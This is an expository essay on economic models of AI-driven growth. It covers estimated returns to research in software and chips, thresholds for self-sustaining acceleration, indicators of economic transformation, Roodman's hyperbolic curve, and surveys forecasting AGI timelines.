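Benjamin Jones expects the effect of AI to differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics consists almost entirely of thinking, so a very intelligent AI system could speed it up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments.

Suppose AI did all the work of human researchers at no cost, but laboratories still needed the buildings, materials and equipment that now take up a third of their budgets. According to his equation, progress would be nine times as fast if laboratories used the money saved on salaries to buy more of them, but only three times as fast if they could not get any more.

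A richer economy could build more of most kinds of research equipment, but some experiments would still take years. For example, a medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Laboratories can run many trials at once, and AI might predict some results without a trial. But when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, extra machines can't shorten the waiting time.

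Data could be another limit, if machines can learn some tasks only from records of real activity. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive at a task as they accumulate data about it. When tasks are complements, those with little data hold back output, so companies invest more in machines for them. The shortage of data can slow growth for a time, but this investment produces more data, and machines eventually take over every task. If tasks can easily replace one another, companies may instead keep investing where they already have the most data, and automation may remain limited to a few tasks.

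Energy and land could be harder to replace than the usual calculation assumes. It gives natural resources a small, fixed share of output, so they slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek also discuss a resource in fixed supply that is a gross complement to everything else. As machines became more plentiful, the resource's share of output would rise towards 100%, and growth would eventually stop.

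They think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. For example, the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so people could keep extracting them if they had enough energy.

The faster the economy grew, the sooner it would run short of energy. Energy use would have to rise about 5,000-fold to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. At 3% growth a year, that would take about 290 years. At 30%, it would take about 32 years, and solar panels would compete with farms and cities for land well before then. Energy is therefore unlikely to prevent growth from accelerating, but it could end explosive growth within a few decades unless the economy produced far more with each unit of energy.

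## Measured returns to research and how much of it AI now does

How much automating research would speed up growth depends partly on r, the percentage gain in technology from 1% more research input, and partly on the share of research that machines already do. Researchers have tried to measure both, especially in software and computer chips, the two fields that make AI cheaper and more capable.

### How economists estimate r

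The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues put these rates at 35% and about 6.7% a year, which gives an r of about 5 and corresponds to their β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, r is about 1/3.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It is exact if technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, but it can mislead otherwise. For example, if the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would still improve for many years, and dividing its growth rate by the researchers' growth rate of zero would give an infinite r.

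More elaborate methods fit the whole research equation to data from many dates. The equation has three unknown numbers (λ, β and the constant c), so fitting it requires data from at least four dates, even if the data are perfect. Real data also include chance events. The computing power that Stockfish, a chess program, needed to play at a given level fell gradually until 2020, then fell sharply when its developers added a neural network. A method that allows only for small, continuous fluctuations can give a wrong estimate of r when progress jumps like this. Erdil and colleagues find that even two very similar ways of modelling chance can give substantially different estimates.

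A useful measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no available measure does. Researchers surely matter, but research effort and technology both tend to rise steadily, so it is hard to tell whether one affects the other or they rise together by coincidence.

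### Who counts as a researcher

The estimate for chips depends heavily on whose research one counts. The table applies the naive method to the alternative counts that Bloom and colleagues tried.

| Research counted | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest-growing industry measure | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Main measure | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Fastest-growing industry measure | 26-fold | 4.6 |
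| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.6 |

Narrow measures usually grow faster, and so give a lower r, because a new firm or field starts from almost nothing.

Broad measures have the opposite problem of including research that contributed little. For some technologies, nobody can determine which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but the decline depended on research into electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't find a way to add up all the relevant work.

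Such spillovers from other fields can bias estimates of r in either direction. If research in the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than research in the field itself, total research input grew more slowly than the measured part, so the true r is higher than the estimate; the reverse holds if it grew faster. Spillovers also limit the effect of automating a single field's research. If half of the progress in chips came from research outside the chip industry, automating the industry's own research would directly speed up only the other half.

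For AI software, the most important unmeasured input is probably computing power. Suppose software improves by 40% a year and the number of researchers grows by 20%, so the naive method gives an r of 2. But researchers also use computers to run experiments. If that computing power doubles every year and contributes as much to research as the people do, total research input grows by about 60% a year and r is only 0.67.

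A fall in researchers' average ability has the opposite effect, because it means effective research input grew more slowly than measured input. Ekerdt and Wu argue that dividing research spending by wages may not fully correct for this, so their estimate of r for the whole economy is about 3/5 instead of 1/3.

Measuring technology can be just as hard as measuring research. One estimate puts total factor productivity growth in China at 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004. Another puts it close to zero because it uses different figures for China's output in 1978. With the same research data, the first estimate would give a positive r and the second an r near 0.

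### Software

Better software can increase the number of AI systems doing research without any new chips. If a system needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which can then improve the software further. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether this feedback loop could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

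In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, which means r must be above 1.

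The next table gives estimates of r that Eth and Davidson report, most of them from Epoch AI. The values of β are calculated assuming that λ is 1.

| Field | r | β |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 | 0.3 |
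| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 0.25 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 | 0.2 |
| Computer hardware over a longer period | About 7 | 0.14 |

The figure for image recognition is among the more relevant to AI, but its plausible range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

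Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates for two omitted factors. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it tools, and these gains multiply those from more efficient training. New software also lets AI do things it couldn't before, which efficiency figures don't fully capture. They think each factor could as much as double r, and their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

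But most of this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could run fewer large experiments, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They argue that more efficient software would reduce the computing power experiments need, and developers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

The threshold of 1 is near the middle of Eth and Davidson's final range, so we can't tell from it whether software progress would keep accelerating on its own. The adjustments are also judgements, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold. Eth and Davidson think this kind of acceleration is reasonably likely, but they say we can't be confident either way.

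Even an r below 1 would allow a period of fast progress. Suppose full automation initially cuts the doubling time of software efficiency to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the calculated efficiency becomes infinite in less than three months. Training a large model currently takes months, so real progress would be slower unless developers also shortened training.

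### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

Software progress is easier to sustain if chips also improve and a growing economy buys more of them. Davidson and colleagues model these feedback loops together across several research sectors. The result depends on how much an increase in AI labour (the total work AI systems can do) leads to further increases.

Suppose AI labour increases by 1%, and machines do a share f of the tasks in a given sector. The sector's total labour input then rises by f percent. In the long run, this increases AI labour again in four ways:

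- More software research improves software by r × f percent, so the same chips do more work.
- More chip research improves chips by r × f percent.
- More labour in production raises output by f percent, and the economy can buy that many more chips.
- More research in the rest of the economy raises general productivity by r × f percent. Output rises by more than this, because higher output also pays for more ordinary machines and buildings. Dividing by labour's share of income gives the full effect.

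If these increases add up to more than 1%, AI labour grows faster and faster. The condition for growth that is faster than exponential can therefore be written as:

r(software) × f(software) + r(chips) × f(chips) + f(production) + r(general) × f(general) / labour share > 1

An r of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 1/3 for general research, with a labour share of 0.6, gives:

f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + f(production) + 0.56 × f(general) > 1

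If machines do the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.56 × f, so growth becomes explosive once f passes 13%. The threshold is 17% if they work only in software and chip research, and 20% if they work only in chip research. Fully automating software research alone would only bring the left side to exactly 1, the borderline between acceleration and steady exponential growth.

The threshold for chips is only 20% because r is so high. If machines do 20% of chip research, doubling AI labour raises total research input by only about 15%. But with an r of 5, 15% more research eventually doubles what chips can do, which doubles AI labour again.

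The thresholds are also far lower than in the earlier calculation, which required automating 58% of human work in both research and production. In that calculation, machines became more productive only as general technology improved, and r was 1/3. Here, better chips and software increase AI labour directly, and r is much higher in both fields.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give chip-research tasks about ten times the weight of production tasks. With the values above, a chip-research task has five times the weight of a production task and about nine times the weight of a general-research task. They also find that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would be enough to double long-run growth. At 8%, the sum is 0.6, so every 1% rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on.

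All these thresholds assume that faster progress on automated tasks can make up for slow progress on the others, so they leave out bottlenecks.

### How the thresholds depend on β

The following table recalculates the thresholds from the same condition with one value changed at a time.

| Values used | All sectors | Software and chip research | Chip research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
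| Original values | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| β for chips is 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 100% |
| β for chips is 3 | 35% | 75% | Impossible | 100% |
| β for software is 0.5 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 50% |
| β for software is 2 | 14% | 18% | 20% | Impossible |
| r for general research is 3/5 | 12.5% | 17% | 20% | 100% |

The low thresholds come mostly from the estimate for chips. Doubling β for chips raises the threshold for all sectors from 13% to 20%, but doubling β for software raises it only to 14%. Ekerdt and Wu's correction has almost no effect on the threshold.

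The estimate for chips covers several decades in which engineers kept making transistors smaller. Eth and Davidson point out that r for software must eventually fall to 0 as software approaches its physical limits, and the same must be true of chips. If research on chips became as hard as research in the rest of the economy, machines would have to do 35% of the tasks in every sector, or 75% of software and chip research.

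### How long the acceleration would take

A sum above 1 means growth would eventually accelerate, but the acceleration could be very slow. After a permanent increase in chip research, a β of 0.2 and progress of 35% a year imply that only about half of the eventual improvement would arrive within ten years. For software, training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so with a β of 1, about half of the improvement would arrive within eight months.

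So if an economy passed the threshold mainly by automating chip research, the effect on growth might not be visible for a long time. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that when the sum is only a little above 1, output might take many decades to reach infinity.

Their simulation is much faster because machines do all the software research. Machines also do 5% of tasks in every other sector. Software then contributes 1 to the sum and the other sectors contribute 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chips. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, or infinite output, within six years.

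Davidson and colleagues base this simulation on very steep recent trends in AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. With the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, the amount of work AI could do grows roughly tenfold a year. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues describe it as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

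The result also depends on r for software. If r is 0.5, the low end of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, the sum is 0.83 and there is no singularity. Machines would then have to do about 8% of the tasks in the other sectors, rather than 5%, to bring the sum above 1.

### What AI now does in research

Nobody has directly measured the automation share f for AI research. The AI company Anthropic published a related figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, reporting that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

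If f for software research were 26%, it would add only 0.26 to the sum in the condition. If AI also did 26% of chip research, the sum would be 1.56, well above the threshold. Anthropic's index covers only Anthropic's own research, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the world's chip research.

There are also good reasons not to treat the index as f. In the model, a task counts as automated only when machines can do it without people. A project that Claude leads may still need someone to choose the question, supervise the work and judge the result, which would all count as human tasks. The model also weights tasks by how much they contribute to research, whereas a share of projects or working time could give a routine test as much weight as a decision that determines the next year's research.

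AI may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a laboratory's staff run 74 experiments, as before, and an AI system runs 26 extra ones of little value. AI now leads 26% of the experiments, but it has not taken over any task from the staff, and research is hardly any faster.

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, but this doesn't show that AI has little effect on research. If AI were infinitely fast at 26% of tasks and the staff moved to the rest, progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Benjamin Jones uses for research. If bottlenecks are that strong, we should expect less than a twofold acceleration at this level of automation, even if the 26% did measure f.

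Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI fails, but they show that a system can do all the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

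In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were still too weak to sustain themselves, meaning that the sum in the condition above was below 1. AI's contribution can still be large and growing, because below that threshold each improvement still leads to further, successively smaller ones.

### Signs in the wider economy

If AI were already causing explosive growth, economic statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed several tests for this and concluded that a singularity was not near. He reached the same conclusion in the 2021 version of the paper, which has six tests:

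- Capital can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The amount of capital is rising relative to output.
- Computers and other information technology make up a rising share of capital.
- A rising amount of productivity growth is missing from official statistics.

One test of automation is capital's share of income, which should approach 100% if machines can do everything people do and their number keeps growing.

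The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of these tests and adds nine other indicators. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because AI could move it in either direction. The ratio might rise if companies build up large amounts of AI equipment before it is very productive, but it might fall in a fully automated economy if each machine produces more and more. The paper also leaves out the other two tests because they are too hard to measure regularly.

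The results for 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information technology as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

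The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no decisive evidence of a transformation. Output and productivity growth, the indicators that should rise most directly, show no break from the past.

The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The tracker rates an indicator by comparing its recent values with a simulated range based on data up to 2019. Values in the top fifth of the range count as mild evidence, and values in the top twentieth count as strong. But the range stays centred on the indicator's trend value in 2010, so an indicator that was already rising before then can receive a strong rating just by continuing to rise. Both indicators rated strong have followed long upward trends.

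Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that workers' share of US income was at a record low in September 2026, but describes this as happening before the AI boom has even begun. Nordhaus's test checks for a falling workers' share, but such a fall can have other causes. For example, companies with little competition can raise prices and keep more of their revenue as profit without automating anything.

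### Following money along the supply chain

Trammell, who works on the Stanford tracker, has calculated a more specific measure of how close any industry is to running without people. In his interview with Epoch AI, he explains it with the example of a $5 cup of coffee. Of the $5, $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to its suppliers. The suppliers pay part of their $3 to their workers, part to their owners and the rest to suppliers further back.

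If every supplier divides its revenue in the same proportions as the café, half of the $5 eventually reaches workers and half reaches owners of capital. Trammell calls the owners' part the network-adjusted capital share. He calculates it from official tables of what each American industry buys from the others.

If machines ran an entire supply chain, including the production of more machines, this share would be 100%, and production could continue without workers. A rising share for computer chips would show that AI was taking over the production of its own hardware, perhaps before AI had much effect on the rest of the economy.

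Trammell found these shares had all been essentially flat. For semiconductors the share has stayed at about 50%, although the detailed data appear only every five years and are always out of date. The Stanford tracker uses a broader category, electronics, where the share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

In the same interview, Trammell said that Nordhaus's indicators were also as flat as before, which doesn't match the tracker's later strong rating for capital's share of income. This may be partly because the tracker counts the continuation of an old upward trend as evidence, whereas Trammell was looking for a break from the trend.

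Evidence from American supply chains could also understate how much automation is possible. Trammell points out that Japan has more automation in many industries, and methods used there could spread to other countries quickly.

He compares Nordhaus's approach to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. Nordhaus's method works best if AI spreads gradually through the economy. If AI first sped up software research inside a few companies, output and capital's share of income might hardly change until the acceleration was well under way.

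Output statistics could miss even a very large change because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. A new product has a small share at first because it is expensive and few people buy it. The share rises as the product becomes cheaper and sales increase, then falls once people have as much as they want, as food's share did long ago.

If automation makes one product after another almost free, spending moves to newer products that are still hard to make, so measured growth depends mostly on how quickly those improve. Trammell thinks it would be strange if this kept growth near today's rate indefinitely. But he thinks measured growth might stay fairly low for a while, even after full automation had begun to change the world dramatically.

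## What the slowdown means for forecasts of timing

Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047, and some people take this as a sign that AGI will arrive by then. Whether the curve supports that forecast depends on why growth stopped accelerating.

### How the curve produces a date

If growth follows g = s × y^B, the time left until the curve reaches infinity depends only on B and on the growth rate that the equation gives for today's output:

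years left = 1 / (B × g)

In 2019, gross world product was $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, and Roodman's equation gives growth of 7.1% a year at that level. With a B of 0.552, the smooth curve reaches infinity about 25 years later, in 2044. The median in his full model is 2047 because of the random shocks.

The table applies the equation, without shocks, to GWP at the start of each decade.

| Start | GWP ($ trillion) | Equation's average growth to the next date | Recorded growth | Year of infinity |
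|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8.4 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2044 |
| 1970 | 13.8 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2034 |
| 1980 | 20.0 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 2032 |
| 1990 | 27.1 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 2034 |
| 2000 | 36.8 | 5.8% | 3.9% | 2037 |
| 2010 | 53.7 | 7.4% | 3.6% | 2040 |
| 2019 | 73.6 | – | – | 2044 |

Growth was faster than the curve implies until about 1980 and has been slower since. These errors cancel, so total growth between 1960 and 2019 was about what the curve implies. That match is weak evidence for the curve, because its parameters were partly estimated from those same years. The curve also implies that the growth rate should have roughly tripled as the economy became nine times as large, but the rate fell.

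When recorded growth is half the rate the equation predicts, each year that passes shortens the predicted wait for infinite output by only six months. If GWP grew by 3% a year from 2019 to 2026, the equation would now predict 8% growth and infinite output in about 2049. If growth stayed at 3% forever, the predicted date would keep moving later and never arrive.

Refitting the model with newer data also changes B and s, which can move the date further. In Roodman's refits, adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median from 2031 to 2047, so over those 19 years the forecast explosion came only three years closer.

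### Three readings of the slowdown

The slow growth could be bad luck. The model's shocks are large enough to allow decades of growth below the curve, and Roodman leaves open whether growth has slowed for good or only paused for a century or so. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. If this one is also a pause, the old relationship still holds and the predicted date is somewhat later.

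How far a slowdown delays the predicted date depends on how long it lasts. Starting from gross world product in 1 CE, the equation reaches infinity in the early twelfth century. Growth over the next thousand years was so slow that, starting from gross world product in 1000 CE, the equation reaches infinity in the late nineteenth century. So even if growth always returns to the curve eventually, the predicted date can be wrong by centuries.

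The pattern since 1960 doesn't look much like chance. Roodman ranks each recorded value of GWP within the range his model predicted, and from 1960 onwards every value ranks lower than the one before. If these seven ranks were independent, they would fall in that order about once in 5,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because we chose the run after seeing it.

Alternatively, the feedback loop from output to researchers may have broken when richer societies began to have fewer children. In that case, the curve gives no date for an explosion, because it describes an economy in which the loop works. Growth should stay moderate until machines can replace researchers and workers, so forecasting an explosion means forecasting when that will happen.

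Steady growth may be the normal state of a modern economy, and the earlier acceleration may have been a one-off change from farming to industry. US income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If this view is right, Roodman's description of the resulting forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. History would then give little reason to expect a growth explosion, although AGI could still cause one for reasons that have no precedent.

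### Which reading the population model favours

In the model that Kremer and Jones developed, the feedback loop depends on higher output producing more people. World population data show that this link now fails badly. Roodman's separate equation for population gives growth of 0.8% a year at the 1968 population and about 1.3% at today's. Actual growth fell over that time from 2.1% to a little under 0.9%. Birth rates fell in most countries as they became richer, which is a systematic change rather than chance.

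The population model supports a broken feedback loop, rather than chance, as the explanation for the slowdown. It also suggests that steady growth won't continue forever, because growth in the model slows once the research workforce stops growing.

The evidence against steady growth as the normal state is weaker. The population model and a simple assumption of constant growth both fit the past century. Roodman also notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant, which is awkward for explanations that rely on population. Ideas from other countries and a rising share of people working in research could explain this, but then the steady growth would be partly a coincidence.

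Without AGI, growth over the next few decades should be similar whether the slowdown came from a broken feedback loop or the economy naturally grows at a steady rate. The two explanations differ mainly in what they imply will happen once output can buy machine researchers.

### Davidson's case against dating AI with the curve

Davidson analysed the model while preparing his own report on explosive growth. The model gives a 50% chance that GWP growth reaches 30% a year by 2043. He considered an argument some people had drawn from this forecast: long-run history suggests that 30% growth is coming soon, only very advanced AI could plausibly cause it, and so very advanced AI is probably coming soon.

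Davidson at first expected to give Roodman's curve more weight than standard forecasts, because Roodman's approach uses far more history and explains technological progress by economic activity, while many standard models assume that technology improves at a constant rate. He changed his mind because semi-endogenous models also explain technological progress, and they fit the period since 1900 better. The main difference between these models and Roodman's approach is that his assumes higher output still leads to more people.

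Roodman's model with several inputs can produce hyperbolic growth even if population is constant. But Davidson notes that this requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the past century of steady growth.

His second reason is that the model bases its forecasts only on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has recently grown. Even with data up to 2019, its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, when growth in the leading economies was nearer 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings take it to about 24%, so the model treats the economy as already halfway to explosive growth. It also skips the slower half, because each doubling of the growth rate on a hyperbolic curve takes less time than the one before.

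Davidson changed the model so that it started from more realistic growth:

| Growth rate in 2020 | Median year in which growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 7%, as in the original model | 2043 |
| 3.5%, the recent world average | About 2075 |
| 2%, as in the leading economies | 2110 or later |

The world average growth rate is the fairer starting point because the curve describes world output, although some of that growth comes from poorer countries catching up. Davidson warns that the adjustments may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. Even so, they show that the 2043 date is so early mostly because it is based on a growth rate that the world economy has not had.

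Davidson doubts that measurement error explains the gap between recent growth and the hyperbolic trend. New products such as smartphones and free online services are hard to value in official statistics, so true growth may be higher than recorded growth. But statistics for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same problem, so correcting for it might not raise recent growth relative to earlier growth. Estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email also seem too small to close the gap.

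Davidson's most important objection would apply even if the curve fitted recent data well. Advanced AI would restore the loop, but a model that assumes the loop is already working can't predict when that will happen. The pace afterwards could also be very different, because it would depend on what an AI worker costs to run, how easily AI can be improved, and whether people are willing to hand over their work. Davidson concludes that the curve is useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, but of little use for predicting when.

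### Forecasts that start from AI progress

Other forecasters try to date AGI directly, from measurements of AI or from expert judgement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts several milestones separately. One is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median for AGI moved in the other direction, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

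In a later update, the AI Futures Project reports slightly earlier dates and explains a simple way to calculate them. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, a gain of 1. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The result depends only slightly on the present speedup. If AI made coding only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give about 44 months. The result depends much more on the doubling time, which is based partly on surveys asking AI company employees to estimate their own speedup. Two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, give similar dates. All three methods require the forecasters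 to guess what level of speedup, revenue or task length counts as an automated coder.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions with different definitions of AGI. Its forecasts here are as of 26 July 2026.

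| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a conversation test, language and maths tests, and plays a classic video game | August 2028 |
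| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a longer conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

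The last two dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Combining this with the expert median gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives about 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between those years.

The AI Futures Project also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary pause would make the actual dates later than the ones it forecasts.

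Different definitions explain only part of the twenty-year gap. Kokotajlo's standard for AGI is in some ways harder to meet than the panel's, yet his date is much earlier. The forecasters mainly disagree about how quickly AI will improve, and early evidence suggests the panel may be too cautious. It expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes during the survey, although success at software tasks is still a long way from success in every office job.

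### Why agreement with 2047 would not confirm the curve

The superforecasters' median and Roodman's median are both 2047, but Roodman's is for when output becomes infinite, and the superforecasters' is for when a panel would agree that AI can do most office work. If Roodman's curve were right, economic growth would be far above normal long before 2047. Starting from output in 2019, growth on the smooth version of the curve passes 10% a year around 2026, when actual growth is a little over 3%.

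If engineers built AGI in 2047 after two more decades of 3% growth, and growth then exploded, the hyperbolic curve would have predicted the year correctly but not the steady growth before it. That history would fit much better with the view that the feedback loop behind hyperbolic growth had broken, and that AGI arrived when engineers worked out how to build it rather than when the economy reached a certain size.

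The forecasts and the curve could also easily match by chance, because both cover a wide range of dates. The forecasts in the table run from 2028 to 2050, and different versions of the curve reach infinity anywhere from 2022 to 2073. World growth that climbed steadily as output rose, even before machines could replace researchers, would be better evidence for the curve.

### What economists expect from advanced AI

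Most economists who have given forecasts expect far less than 30% growth, even with very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper by the Forecasting Research Institute and several co-authors, surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts.

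The survey also described a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the results, economists put the chance of this scenario at 14%, and the chance of a more moderate one at 47%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports the median growth forecasts if the rapid scenario happens:

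| Group | US growth in 2030 | US growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |

For comparison, Morningstar puts growth in the postwar American boom at about 4% a year. Over twenty years, an economy doubles at 3.5% annual growth, becomes 2.8 times as large at 5.3%, and becomes 190 times as large at 30%.

The working paper finds that experts disagree mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would therefore not settle their disagreement about growth.

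The survey doesn't directly test the models in which AGI causes explosive growth. In those models, explosive growth requires machines that can do nearly all the work in the economy, while the survey's scenario specifies only that AI surpasses people at many tasks. If the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, growth of 3.5% is a reasonable forecast. But the economists had no past case to learn from, and people often rely on familiar numbers when a question is far outside their experience.

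### From AGI to faster growth

If AGI arrived in 2030, world output might not grow noticeably faster until years later. Most AGI definitions leave out physical work, so automating many jobs would still require robots. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI could also cost up to five times as much as a human worker, and few employers would replace staff at that price. If the cost fell only as fast as hardware prices, halving every 2.5 years, it would take almost six years to match the cost of a person. Better software would probably shorten this.

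AI workers also have to become numerous before they affect national output. Suppose they can fully replace people, start at 1% of the size of the human workforce, and double in number every year. If labour's share of income is 60%, they add about 0.6 percentage points to growth in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 2.3 in the third. In the fifth year they add more than 8 points. If their number doubled every two years instead, reaching that stage would take about ten years.

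The economists seem to expect the effect to stay small rather than to arrive late. Their median for 2050 is only 0.2 points higher than their median for 2030, and the gap should be much wider if they expected a large effect that took time to arrive. The AI experts' median rises by 1.6 points over the same period, which fits a slow spread through the economy better.

Growth could also speed up before AGI arrives. Spending on chips, data centres and power stations raises output while companies are still trying to build AGI, and AI that can do only some jobs can make those jobs more productive. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches infinite output within six years, machines start out doing all software research but only 5% of tasks elsewhere. A forecast for AGI therefore doesn't set an earliest or latest date for faster growth.
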